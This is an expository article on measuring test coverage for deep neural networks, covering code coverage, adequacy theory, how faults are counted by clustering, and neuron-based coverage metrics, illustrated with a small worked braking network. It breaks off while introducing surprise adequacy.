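# Test coverage for deep learning and the unknown total of fault-inducing behaviours

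## Coverage, adequacy and neural networks: the background

Test coverage is the number of test goals that a set of tests has reached, divided by the total number of goals. For an ordinary program the goals are usually pieces of code, which a tool can count. Since 2017 software engineers have tried to apply the idea to deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples, but the goals there are hard to count. Suppose a test set finds 100 faults in a network, meaning 100 cases in which the network's output is wrong. The tester would like to know what fraction of all the network's faults that is. Testing is nearly over if the network has 110 faults but has hardly begun if it has a million, and nobody knows the total, which is the denominator of that fraction.

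### Statement and branch coverage

Take a program that sets the price of a bus ticket:

```
1  def fare(age):
2      price = 10
3      if age < 12:
4          price = 5
5      return price
```

Lines 2 to 5 are its four statements. A test with age 8 executes all four, so statement coverage is 4 out of 4, or 100%. The condition on line 3 can be true or false, and each outcome is a branch. Age 8 takes only the true branch, so branch coverage is 1 out of 2 until the tester adds a second test, such as age 30. A set of tests that covers every branch also covers every statement, but the reverse doesn't always hold, as the test with age 8 shows. Current tools compute the same ratios on real code. Zhang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROTESTGEN*, define line coverage as the lines executed at least once divided by all executable lines, and branch coverage as the branches taken divided by all branches.

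Testers measure coverage because tests cannot detect a bug unless at least one of them executes the part of the program that contains it. *Towards exhaustive branch coverage with PathCrawler* (2021) starts from this observation. But executing that part may well not be enough to detect the bug.

Testers use coverage scores in several ways, which make different demands on the denominator. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of two decades of work, defines these uses as functions. As a measurement, a criterion takes a program p, its specification s and a test set t, and returns a number C(p, s, t) between 0 and 1. As a stopping rule, it takes the same inputs and returns true if testing may stop and false otherwise. Any measurement M becomes a stopping rule once somebody picks a threshold r and stops testing when M(p, s, t) ≥ r. This works only if the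 score has certain properties. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) asks that adding tests never lower the score, that the order of the tests make no difference, and that the score have a known maximum. Without a maximum, a developer cannot turn the score into a percentage of goals reached or tell when testing is sufficient.

Coverage can also guide the writing of new tests. Zhang and colleagues' system runs the existing tests, lists uncovered paths through the code, works out what inputs would lead down one of them, and passes this to a language model, which writes the test. It repeats this until the tests reach the coverage target or the budget runs out. On 130 Java classes, with the strongest language model they tried, the tests covered an average of 92.91% of lines and 88.89% of branches. This use demands less of a coverage measure,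 which mostly has to show whether a new test reached something the old ones missed. Kim and colleagues therefore grant that a score with no upper limit could still guide a test generator, even though it makes a poor stopping rule.

Research on neural networks has adopted all of these uses of coverage. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers and found that coverage is used to generate test inputs, to choose which inputs to spend effort on, and to judge whether a test set is adequate. Not knowing the total number of fault-inducing behaviours does limited harm to generating inputs, but a great deal of harm to measuring adequacy and deciding when to stop testing, which are the concerns of the tester with 100 faults.

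### Branches that no input can reach

Ordinary software already has a mild form of the problem. Suppose a programmer adds a discount for pensioners to the fare program and puts it in the wrong place:

```
3      if age < 12:
4          price = 5
5          if age > 60:
6              price = 4
7      return price
```

The program now has four branches. Line 6 runs only if a passenger is both under 12 and over 60, so the true branch of line 5 is an infeasible goal, meaning that no input can reach it. The highest possible score is therefore 3 out of 4, or 75%. A tester who doesn't notice this may keep looking for a test that doesn't exist.

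A reader can settle this case by glancing at the code, and an automatic constraint solver could settle it too, but no method works for every program. Zhu and colleagues note that whether a piece of code is dead, meaning that nothing can make it run, is undecidable. If a line of code comes directly after a call to another program, it runs only if that program finishes. A tool that could always tell whether a line is reachable could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

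One remedy is to count only the feasible goals, which Zhu and colleagues call the feasible version of a criterion. This makes a score of 100% attainable, but they point out that the tester may be unable to tell whether the tests have attained it, because an uncovered branch might be dead or just hard to reach. According to *Towards exhaustive branch coverage with PathCrawler*, industrial standards often require 100% coverage of the goals that tests can reach and a justification for each of the rest.

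When nobody has time to write the explanations, the uncertainty remains. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) describes a security researcher who has spent a week running a fuzzer, a tool that generates and executes masses of inputs, and has exercised 60% of a program's branches. The remaining 40% may need another week, or they may all be infeasible, in which case the work is complete. Böhme proposes estimating the number of reachable branches statistically. Infeasible goals also hinder test generation. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier system for handing uncovered paths to a language model without first checking that any input can follow them, so the model may repeatedly attempt an impossible path.

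The uncertainty is limited, however, because a tool can list the branches in the code before the first test runs. If the list has 100 entries and the tests have covered 60, then between 60 and 100 branches are reachable, and the tests have covered between 60% and 100% of them.

Some coverage criteria for ordinary programs cannot be met by any finite test set. Zhu and colleagues use Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor as an example. While both numbers are above zero, the program subtracts the smaller from the larger, or one from the other if they are equal. When one reaches zero, it outputs their sum. Starting from 6 and 4, the pair becomes 2 and 4, then 2 and 2, then 2 and 0, and the output is 2. With this one input, the program enters the loop, leaves it, and subtracts in both directions, which covers every branch. But each additional pass through the loop makes a new path through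 the program, and the number of passes has no limit, so no finite test set can cover every path. Testers who want path coverage therefore settle for a finite selection, such as all sections of path up to a fixed length.

### Test adequacy

A test set is adequate if it satisfies some rule, or criterion, for when testing can stop. Early work on adequacy had a more ambitious aim than reaching a coverage percentage. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart set out to prove that properly structured tests can show their absence. They gave two conditions, which Zhu and colleagues restate, that a criterion must meet for one successful test set to guarantee a correct program. A criterion is reliable if the program either passes on every test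 set that satisfies the criterion or fails on every one. A criterion is valid if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion can reveal it.

Together, validity and reliability guarantee that a program has no errors if it passes any one test set that satisfies the criterion. If the program did contain an error, then by validity some satisfying test set would make it fail. By reliability, all satisfying test sets give the same result, so the program could not have passed any of them.

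The fare program shows how hard the conditions are to meet. Suppose the bus company charges half fare for children up to and including 12, so that line 3 should read `age <= 12`. The test sets {8, 30} and {8, 12} both cover every branch, but the program passes the first and fails the second, because it charges a twelve-year-old 10. Branch coverage is therefore valid for this program, since one test set that satisfies it exposes the mistake, but unreliable, since another misses it. Both sets also cover every statement and every path, so changing to one of those criteria would not help. Goodenough and Gerhart made the general point in 1975 that testing all statements, all conditions or all paths is usually not enough. Reliability alone is easy to achieve. The criterion "test age 30 and nothing else" always gives the same verdict on this program, but it is worthless because it never exposes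 the mistake.

Zhu and colleagues report that researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion meets both conditions, and turned from ideal criteria to usable approximations. Statement coverage and branch coverage are two such approximations, which a tool can calculate but which lack the guarantee of an ideal criterion.

### A neural network small enough to work out by hand

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input.

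Here is an invented network with three neurons. It receives a car's speed and the gap to the car in front, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and its output determines whether the car brakes. Its first layer has two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(2 × speed − gap)

h2 = ReLU(gap − speed)

A final neuron computes out = h1 − h2, without ReLU, and the car brakes if the result is above zero.

| Speed | Gap | h1 | h2 | out | Action |
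|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | brake |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | do not brake |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | do not brake |

In a real network, a training algorithm, not a programmer, sets weights like the 2 and the −1. It repeatedly runs the network on a large set of examples, compares the outputs with the right answers, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) emphasises that developers can influence the resulting rules only indirectly, by changing the training data or the layout of the network.

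This is why code coverage is nearly useless here. As a program, the whole network is a handful of lines:

```
def relu(z):
    return max(0, z)

def brake(speed, gap):
    h1 = relu(2*speed - gap)
    h2 = relu(gap - speed)
    out = h1 - h2
    return out > 0
```

Any input executes every line, so one test gives 100% statement coverage, and the code has no branches to miss. Writing ReLU with an explicit `if` would create two branches, but the first row of the table covers both, because the input to ReLU is 1.2 for h1 and −0.4 for h2. Larger networks reuse the same few lines for thousands of neurons, so almost any input executes them all. Whether the network is good or dangerous depends entirely on its weights, which the program treats as data. Retraining could reverse the braking rule without changing a line of code, and coverage would still be 100%.

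Pei and colleagues measured code coverage on 15 neural networks, whose tasks ranged from reading handwritten digits to detecting malware. For most of the networks, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the lines of Python code, and ten inputs did so for all 15. Those same ten inputs raised no more than 34% of the neurons in any network above an activation threshold of 0.75. Pei and colleagues used this gap to argue for counting active neurons instead of lines, a measure they named neuron coverage. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists the same problem among the obstacles to certifying neural networks for flight, since a single test case can yield 100% structural coverage.

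### Oracles

Testers use the term "oracle" for whoever or whatever judges whether an output is right. The fare program's oracle is the bus company's price list, but the braking network has no such list. In the third row of the table, the car moves at medium speed with a wide gap and does not brake. Whether that is a fault depends on what a driving instructor, or some other authority, says the car should have done. Guo and colleagues likewise define an inference error as a deviation of the model's output from the expected result for a given input under a given task specification.

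The expected result is usually a label that a person has attached to the input. Labels take money and time to collect, and some are hard to get regardless of budget. Pei and colleagues give the example of malware, where even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without executing it. Testers have therefore looked for substitutes for labels.

One approach is to give the same input to several systems built for the same job and treat disagreement as a sign of error. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, call such systems pseudo-oracles, after an older idea from conventional testing. Pei and colleagues relied on them throughout, using three networks for each dataset. The method misses a mistake when all the networks make it, because their outputs then agree.

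Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output and checks whether it does. For example, slightly darkening a photograph of a road should not change which way a driving network steers. In one case in *DeepXplore* it did: the network correctly steered left on a bend, but steered right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same picture. A metamorphic check can also miss errors, since a network that steers right on both pictures would pass.

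Each oracle detects some errors and misses others, so the total number of faults in a network depends on the oracle. Two testers with the same network and images can therefore be trying to estimate different totals if they use different oracles.

### Two meanings of "data flow"

Counting a network's faults still requires a unit. Researchers who write about fault coverage sometimes use "data flows", a term that already had a different meaning in conventional testing.

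In conventional testing, a data flow runs from the point where a program gives a variable a value to a point where it uses that value, without reassigning the variable in between. Su, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey on Data-Flow Testing*, call this a def-use pair, short for definition and use. In the original fare program, the variable `price` has two pairs, one from line 2 to line 5, which age 30 exercises, and one from line 4 to line 5, which age 8 exercises. Su and colleagues' slightly longer example, a program that raises x to the power y, has 19 statements, 8 branches and 20 def-use pairs.

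At least one of the 20 pairs is infeasible. The program gives the result variable an initial value, overwrites it in a loop, and later uses the variable in a branch taken only when y is above zero. The initial value could reach that use only if the program skipped the loop, but the program always enters the loop when y is above zero. Like branches, then, def-use pairs can be infeasible, and deciding which ones are feasible is again undecidable. But as with branches, an analysis of the code produces the full list before any test runs.

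*Themis* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to infer coverage from how neurons respond to noise. It uses "data flow" to mean the list of all the activations that one input produces, one number for each neuron, though it also applies the phrase loosely to the statements and branches of ordinary software. In the braking network, the data flow of the first row is (1.2, 0, 1.2) and that of the third is (0.1, 0.4, −0.3). Pei and colleagues counted 94,059 neurons in ResNet50, an image classifier, so one photograph gives a list of 94,059 numbers.

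A tester obtains these lists by running inputs, not by reading the code, and a slightly different input usually gives a different list. For example, raising the speed in the third row from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the data flow to (0.12, 0.39, −0.27). The number of possible data flows is finite, because computers store numbers with limited precision, but it is too large to test them all, and Huang and colleagues describe it as infinite. Even if one records only whether each neuron is on or off, the 268 neurons of LeNet-5, a small network among the 15 that reads handwritten digits, allow 2^268 patterns, or about 5 × 10^80. Some of these patterns cannot arise from any image, and nobody has a list of which ones.

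A data flow is fault-inducing if the oracle judges the resulting output wrong. Huang and colleagues want coverage to measure the share of all fault-inducing data flows that the tests have explored. They attribute the weaknesses of earlier methods to testers not knowing what triggers these data flows or how many there are. The tester who had covered 60 of 100 branches could at least place the true share between 60% and 100%. The tester who has found 100 faults knows that the total is at least 100 but has no practically useful upper limit, so the share could be anywhere from almost 0% to 100%.

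It is also unclear whether 100 is the right numerator. If the car should have braked at a speed of 0.5, it presumably should have braked at 0.51 too. The two inputs produce the same wrong result through different data flows, so the tester has to decide whether to count them as one fault or two.

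## What counts as one fault in a neural network

The wrong decisions at speeds 0.5 and 0.51 count as one fault or two depending on the unit of counting, which can change a network's total from one to tens of thousands. The braking network's formulas make the car brake whenever the gap is less than 1.5 times the speed. Suppose the oracle is a driving instructor who wants the car to brake whenever the gap is less than twice the speed. The network is then wrong whenever the gap is at least 1.5 times but less than twice the speed. Both decisions fall in this range because the gap was 0.9 each time.

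If the sensors report speed and gap to two decimal places, the network gets 833 of its 10,201 possible inputs wrong. With three decimal places, it gets 83,333 wrong. On a graph of speed against gap, the failing inputs form a single wedge however precise the sensors are. A tester who has found 100 failing inputs has found 12% of the total at two decimal places and 0.12% at three, but has found every fault if the wedge counts as one fault.

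### Failures and faults

In conventional testing, a failure is an observable wrong result, and a fault is the mistake in the program that causes it. Writing `age < 12` instead of `age <= 12` in the fare program is one fault, but it may cause thousands of failures, one for each twelve-year-old who pays full fare. Testers would rather find many distinct faults than many failures, because repairing one fault removes every failure it causes.

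Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, apply the distinction to machine learning. They define a fault as the latent cause of a failure and say that it can lie in the training data, the definition of the model or the learning framework. Inside the trained network, a cause is hard to identify. The fare program's mistake is clearly on line 3, but the braking network has at least two candidates. Changing the weight of h2 in the final neuron from −1 to 0 makes the network agree with the instructor on every input. Changing the 2 in the formula for h1 to a 3 instead has the same effect, so there is no reason to call one weight the fault rather than the other.

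Faults are harder to locate in larger networks. Developers usually repair these networks by retraining, which changes all the weights together, so even a successful repair doesn't show where the fault was. Aghababaeyan (2024) adds in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability* that failures often come from complex interactions between the input and what the network has learned, which makes a fault hard to define clearly.

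Testers can count at least five different things instead:

- A failing input is an input on which the oracle judges the output wrong.
- A noise-sensitive input is one whose output changes when the tester adds a small disturbance. For a network M, an input I and a disturbance E, the condition is M(I+E) ≠ M(I).
- A failing region is a connected set of failing inputs, like the wedge, which one can cross in tiny steps without meeting a correct output.
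- A failure cluster is a group of failing inputs that are similar enough to suggest a common cause.
- A training mistake is an error that a person made in the training program, the data or the settings.

Failing inputs are the easiest to count when labels are available. Checking for noise sensitivity requires no labels, which makes it attractive where labels are expensive, and Huang and colleagues' method also relies on noise. But sensitivity to noise is a different property from producing the wrong output. Byun and colleagues distinguish generalisation, where a tester looks for an input with the wrong output, from robustness to corruption, where the tester looks for a disturbance, such as a change in brightness, that alters the output. They complain that many testing papers conflate such properties.

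Failing regions are easy to draw when the input is two numbers, but a photograph may consist of thousands. Two failing photographs could belong to the same region, connected by a chain of intermediate images that also fail but that nobody has tested. A list of failing photographs is therefore not enough to count the regions they occupy.

### Counting faults by clustering

Clustering is a way to get from failures back to causes without looking for a faulty weight. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, needed a fault count to check whether coverage scores track faults. They assumed that images fail for the same reason if they look alike and the network gets them wrong in the same way. Their procedure has five steps:

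1. Run the trained network on its training images and its test images, and keep every image that it misclassifies.
2. Feed each of these images to VGG-16, a separate network that had already learned from over 14 million labelled images, and record 512 numbers describing features such as shapes and colours. Add the true class and the class that the network predicted, which makes 514 numbers per image.
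3. Compress the 514 numbers into fewer with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Without this step the points lie too thinly for most clustering algorithms to find boundaries between groups.
4. Run HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that treats each dense area of points as a cluster and the points in sparse areas as outliers. Discard the outliers.
5. Count the clusters, each of which stands for one fault. A test set detects a fault if it contains at least one image from that cluster.

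Steps 3 and 4 need settings, including how tightly UMAP may pack the points, how many neighbours it considers and how small a group HDBSCAN accepts as a cluster. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations for each network and dataset. They kept the one with the best scores on two standard measures, which reward clusters that are compact and well separated, and also inspected the clusters by eye. The results for digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN) were:

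| Dataset | Network | Misclassified training images | Misclassified test images | Outliers among test images | Clusters (faults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 8,055 | 1,215 | 58 | 85 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 9,754 | 1,542 | 72 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-4 | 5,636 | 1,157 | 101 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer network | 1,173 | 1,707 | 56 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 2,191 | 1,384 | 78 | 177 |
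| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 151 | 3,009 | 213 | 147 |

Counting clusters instead of misclassified images can change which of two networks looks worse. On CIFAR-10, ResNet20 misclassified 3,575 images in all and the 12-layer network misclassified 2,880, but the 12-layer network had more clusters.

To check that a cluster corresponds to a single fault, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained the two CIFAR-10 networks on their original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster. They then tested the retrained network on the other 15% and on the other clusters. The original networks had got all of these images wrong. If the images in a cluster share a cause, retraining should help most with that cluster's remaining images, and it did. Over the ten largest clusters, the retrained 12-layer network got an average of 66.64% of the held-out images right, against 27.74% in other clusters. For ResNet20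 the figures were 69% and 29.8%.

This is good evidence that the clusters are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that there are exactly 187 faults. A network that learns from some images will tend to do better on similar ones even if they don't share a single cause. The gains of nearly 30 percentage points elsewhere also suggest that the clusters are not fully separate, although retraining may correct some borderline images by chance. The ten largest clusters provide little evidence about the smallest ones, where it is least clear whether to split or merge. Aghababaeyan and colleagues call the count an approximation that underestimates the total.

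### How the count moves when the clustering changes

Outliers alone could more than double the number of faults counted on SVHN. The method discards 213 misclassified test images as outliers because they resemble too few others. If each had its own cause, the total would be 360 faults instead of 147.

A coarser grouping gives fewer faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe one from Gao and colleagues, who treat two failures as the same type if they share both the true class and the predicted class. All cats that a network mistakes for dogs would be one fault. Ten classes give 10 × 9 = 90 such pairs, so neither CIFAR-10 network could have more than 90 faults. A known maximum is a rare advantage, but this grouping counts a cat in the dark and a cat behind a fence as the same fault if the network mistakes both for dogs.

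The best evidence on how much the method matters comes from experiments in which the researchers knew the causes of failure because they had planted them. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) altered images that six networks had handled correctly, for example by blurring or darkening them, until the networks failed. They mixed these with ordinary failing images and ran 99 combinations of feature extraction, compression and clustering. A combination counted as finding a planted cause if at least 90% of the images in some cluster shared that cause.

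One of the networks detects children left alone in cars, and its images had five planted causes. Attaoui and colleagues clustered them four times with UMAP and DBSCAN, a relative of HDBSCAN, changing only the network that extracted the features. The four runs found two, three, four and all five of the causes. The search range can also limit the count. K-means requires the number of clusters to be set in advance, and the researchers tried only 5 to 35, so they could not have counted more than 35 faults in any network with it.

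Clustering algorithms find rare causes of failure less reliably than frequent ones. Attaoui and colleagues varied how many images each planted cause affected and called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than about 18% of the failing images. One of the best combinations found every frequent cause but only 85% of the infrequent ones, and another found 77% of the frequent causes and 34% of the infrequent ones. The algorithms either discarded the images of a rare cause as outliers or scattered them over other clusters. This is a serious weakness when estimating the faults that testing has missed, since many of those are likely to be rare.

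### Mistakes in the training program, data or settings

Another way to count causes is to look at what the developers did wrong. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, point out that the code that builds a network may be free of bugs while the network still misbehaves, because of a badly chosen training setting or unrepresentative data. They read 1,059 items from the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. From these they collected 375 faults and sorted them into 92 types under five headings:

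- the model, such as too many layers or an unsuitable activation function
- tensors and inputs, such as an array of the wrong shape
- training, the largest group, which includes wrong labels, too little data and a poor learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights)
- the use of graphics processors
- the use of the programming interfaces of deep learning frameworks

Another 21 developers then confirmed the categories in a survey. Of the 15 kinds of fault in the questionnaire, 13 had each been encountered by at least half of these developers, and the least familiar kind had been encountered by 24%.

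The 92 types are only the ones found so far. Humbatova and colleagues stopped reading when a batch produced no new broad categories, but that batch still produced 13 new specific types. The interviews then added 27 more, partly because developers rarely post about training problems on public forums.

*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) defines a deep learning fault as a case where the network is inadequate for its task and the root cause is human error during development or training. By that definition, a carefully trained digit reader that misreads 100 digits in 10,000 may have no faults.

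Even these faults are hard to identify afterwards. Researchers test their debugging tools on benchmarks, which are collections of real faults with their repairs. Jahangirova and colleagues examined 490 entries from five benchmarks and judged 305 suitable for analysis. Only 47 of the 305 (15.4%) kept the original faulty code, repair and training data and used realistic data. In one case, a developer's program for recognising digits was right only 10% of the time because the developer had rescaled the labels by mistake. Correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's repair also changed two activation functions and the number of images per training step, so a tool tested on it would be looking for mistakes that the developer never made.

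Jahangirova and colleagues tried to reproduce 90 faults, after relaxing the data conditions for array-shape errors, where realistic data hardly matters. They succeeded with 49. Because training involves chance, they ran each faulty and repaired program 20 times. When the symptom was poor performance, they required the repair to produce a statistically significant improvement, and nine faults in one benchmark failed this test. Whether a setting counts as a fault can therefore depend on how large an improvement researchers require.

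### The same 500 images, counted three ways

Suppose a network that recognises road signs misreads 500 photographs, all taken at dusk, and has no other failures. A clustering algorithm sorts the photographs into 12 groups, such as stop signs that the network takes for no-entry signs. The developer then discovers that the training program lacks a step that evens out brightness. After the developer adds the step and retrains the network, it reads all 500 photographs correctly. A tester's set had contained 50 of the failing photographs, from three of the groups.

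| Unit | Total | Reached by the tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing input | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Failure cluster | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Training mistake | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All three scores are correct. Estimating how often cars will misread signs requires the failing inputs, weighted by how common each is on the road. The clusters are more useful for deciding which photographs to collect next. The score of 100% is the least reassuring, because the tests showed the effects of the missing step but did not identify it.

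### Hard cases

Some failures persist when the input changes slightly. At speed 0.5 and gap 0.9, the braking network wrongly fails to brake, and it still fails if speed and gap each shift by up to 0.05. A tester who adds noise of that size will not count this input, because noise exposes only inputs near the line where the network switches between braking and not braking. Most of a large failing region may be far from that line.

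The opposite error occurs when the output ought to change. The repaired braking network agrees with the instructor everywhere. At speed 0.4, it correctly brakes for a gap of 0.79 but not for 0.81. A disturbance of 0.02 changes the output, so the tester would record a noise-sensitive input even though the network is never wrong. Slight noise seldom changes what a photograph shows, so this problem should be less common with photographs, but it remains at the boundary between any two classes.

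Labels are often doubtful in the same places. Attaoui and colleagues studied a network that decides whether a driver's eye is open or closed, with labels that switch at an opening of 20 pixels. A person might not see a difference between 19 and 21. Moving the cut-off by two pixels would change the number of failing inputs, perhaps by a lot, but the number of clusters might stay the same if the algorithm groups all the borderline eyes together. For someone counting training mistakes, the label may be the fault. Wrong training labels were among the five most frequent problems in Humbatova and colleagues' interviews.

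Finally, one failure can have two causes. Attaoui and colleagues examined test images for causes already present in the data, and the eye network failed on 283 of these images. In 279 the pupil was in an unrealistic position, and in 192 the opening was close to the cut-off, so at least 188 images had both problems. The clustering algorithms put each image in one cluster at most. For the same 283 failing images, they could therefore report these two causes as one cluster, as two, or as three if the images with both problems form their own group.

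Training mistakes also occur in combination. The 305 benchmark bugs that Jahangirova and colleagues analysed contained 547 faulty elements, with up to 13 in a single bug. They counted an error again each time it recurred in another part of the model, so a wrong activation function in three layers counted as three. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) instead counts a composite fault once for each distinct defect, so the same activation error would arguably count as one.

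## What existing coverage metrics divide by

Coverage metrics for neural networks avoid the need to count faults by splitting the network's possible behaviour into cells and dividing the number of cells that tests reach by the total number of cells. The tester always knows this total, because it follows from how the metric's designers defined the cells.

The braking network is small enough to compute the scores by hand. Take its three earlier inputs as tests, with the driving instructor (brake whenever the gap is less than twice the speed) as the oracle:

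| Test | Speed | Gap | h1 | h2 | out | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | yes |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | no, it should brake |

With sensors that report two decimal places, these tests have found one of the 833 failing inputs, or 0.12%.

### Cells for single neurons

The oldest of these metrics is the neuron coverage of Pei and colleagues, which has one cell per neuron. A test covers a neuron if it raises the neuron's output above a threshold t that the tester picks. For a test set T and a set of neurons N:

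neuron coverage = (number of neurons with output > t for at least one test in T) / |N|

|N| is the number of neurons. The highest outputs of h1, h2 and out in the table are 1.2, 0.7 and 1.2, so at threshold 0 the score is 3/3, or 100%. At threshold 0.75 the tests no longer cover h2, so the score falls to 67%. At 1.25 it is 0%. The tests expose the same single failing input at all three thresholds.

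Small details of the definition also affect the score. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* counts a neuron as covered only if every test raises it above the threshold, although the paper's text makes clear that one test is enough. Under the printed formula, adding tests could lower the score but never raise it. Where layers had outputs in different ranges, Pei and colleagues also rescaled each layer so that its lowest output became 0 and its highest became 1. In the braking network's first layer, this would raise h2 from 0.7 to 1 on test B, so h2 would count as covered at threshold 0.75 after all.

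Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed a finer division. They run the training data through the network, record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, and cut that range into k equal sections. Each section is a cell:

k-multisection coverage = (number of sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Suppose the training data covered all speeds and gaps from 0 to 1. The range is then 0 to 2 for h1, 0 to 1 for h2 and −1 to 2 for out, and tests A, B and C score as follows:

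| k | Sections reached | Sections in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 10 | 8 | 30 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

Three tests can reach at most three of each neuron's k sections, so their score cannot exceed 3/k. A large k therefore gives any small test set a low score, however well chosen the tests are.

Metrics with the same name can also have different denominators. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) restates the metric so that a neuron counts as covered only when the tests have reached all of its sections, so the denominator is the number of neurons. With k = 3, tests A, B and C reach 7 of the 9 sections, so the original metric gives 78%. The survey's version gives 1/3, or 33%, because h2 is the only neuron with all three sections reached.

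Ma and colleagues also wanted to know whether tests push neurons outside the range that the training data produced, where they expected unusual behaviour. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, set out the test conditions. Neuron boundary coverage has two cells per neuron, one above the recorded range and one below it:

boundary coverage = (upper cells reached + lower cells reached) / (2 × |N|)

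Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper cells and divides by |N|. Top-k neuron coverage, from the same family, also divides by |N|, but counts a neuron as covered if some test makes it one of the k most active neurons in its layer.

Boundary coverage depends heavily on the data used to set the ranges. In the braking example, the training data already produced the most extreme outputs possible, so the score is 0/6 and no test can raise it. If the tester instead records the ranges on data with no speed above 0.5, the upper limits of h1 and out both fall to 1. Test A exceeds both limits, so the score becomes 2/6 (33%) with the same network and tests.

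### Cells for pairs of neurons and for paths

A single neuron's output shows little about how neurons affect each other, so *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a rule from aviation software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the line `if fast and close: brake()`, the tester needs a pair of tests in which only `fast` changes and the outcome changes with it, and a similar pair for `close`.

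In Sun and colleagues' version, a neuron is a decision and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. Each cell is a pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Two tests cover a pair if the earlier neuron switches between on and off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the later neuron switches too. Sun and colleagues call this sign-sign coverage:

sign-sign coverage = (neuron pairs that some two tests cover) / (neuron pairs in adjacent layers)

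Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 pairs between them. Excluding the inputs, the braking network has only two pairs, h1 with out and h2 with out. Between tests A and C, h1 stays on, h2 switches on, and the output changes from braking to not braking, so these tests cover the pair of h2 and out. No two of the tests cover the other pair, so the score is 50%. A fourth test with speed 0.5 and gap 0.6 would raise it to 100%, because h1 and out both switch between that test and test B while h2 stays on. The network handles this fourth test correctly, so the score would rise without the test revealing a new failure.

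Sun and colleagues define three further variants, in which a change of value can replace the switch in the earlier neuron, the later one or both. The developer decides how large a change must be to count. The choice of variant can greatly change the score. Usman and colleagues ran the 10,000 standard MNIST test images through LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, and measured 5.77% for sign-sign coverage and 100% for the variant with value changes in both neurons. They used groups of neurons instead of single ones to make the calculation practical on large networks, which changes the denominator again.

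Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, extend the idea from pairs to paths through the whole network. A path in an ordinary program shows which steps led to a result, and they look for an equivalent in four steps:

1. For each training input, work backwards from the output and estimate how much each neuron contributed to the decision. The neurons that contributed most in each layer form the input's critical path.
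2. Within each class that the network predicts, sort similar critical paths into k clusters. Merge each cluster into one typical path, keeping the neurons that recur often enough.
3. For each test, compare its critical path with every typical path of the predicted class, layer by layer. The similarity in a layer is the number of neurons that both paths contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains.
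4. Divide the possible similarities, from 0 to 1, into m equal buckets, and record which buckets the tests reach.

path coverage = (buckets reached) / (classes × k × layers × m)

Xie and colleagues introduced the buckets because the number of paths could in theory be infinite. They used 200 buckets and tried 1, 4 and 7 clusters per class. For a network with ten classes and five layers, the denominators are 10,000, 40,000 and 70,000 respectively. A second version of the metric replaces similarity with the distance between activations, measured up to a limit that the tester sets.

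### Cells for surprise and for features of the input

The buckets in path coverage come from an earlier metric, surprise coverage. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) starts from the view that a network is more likely to fail on inputs unlike its training data. It gives each test input a surprise score by comparing the input's activations with those of the training inputs.

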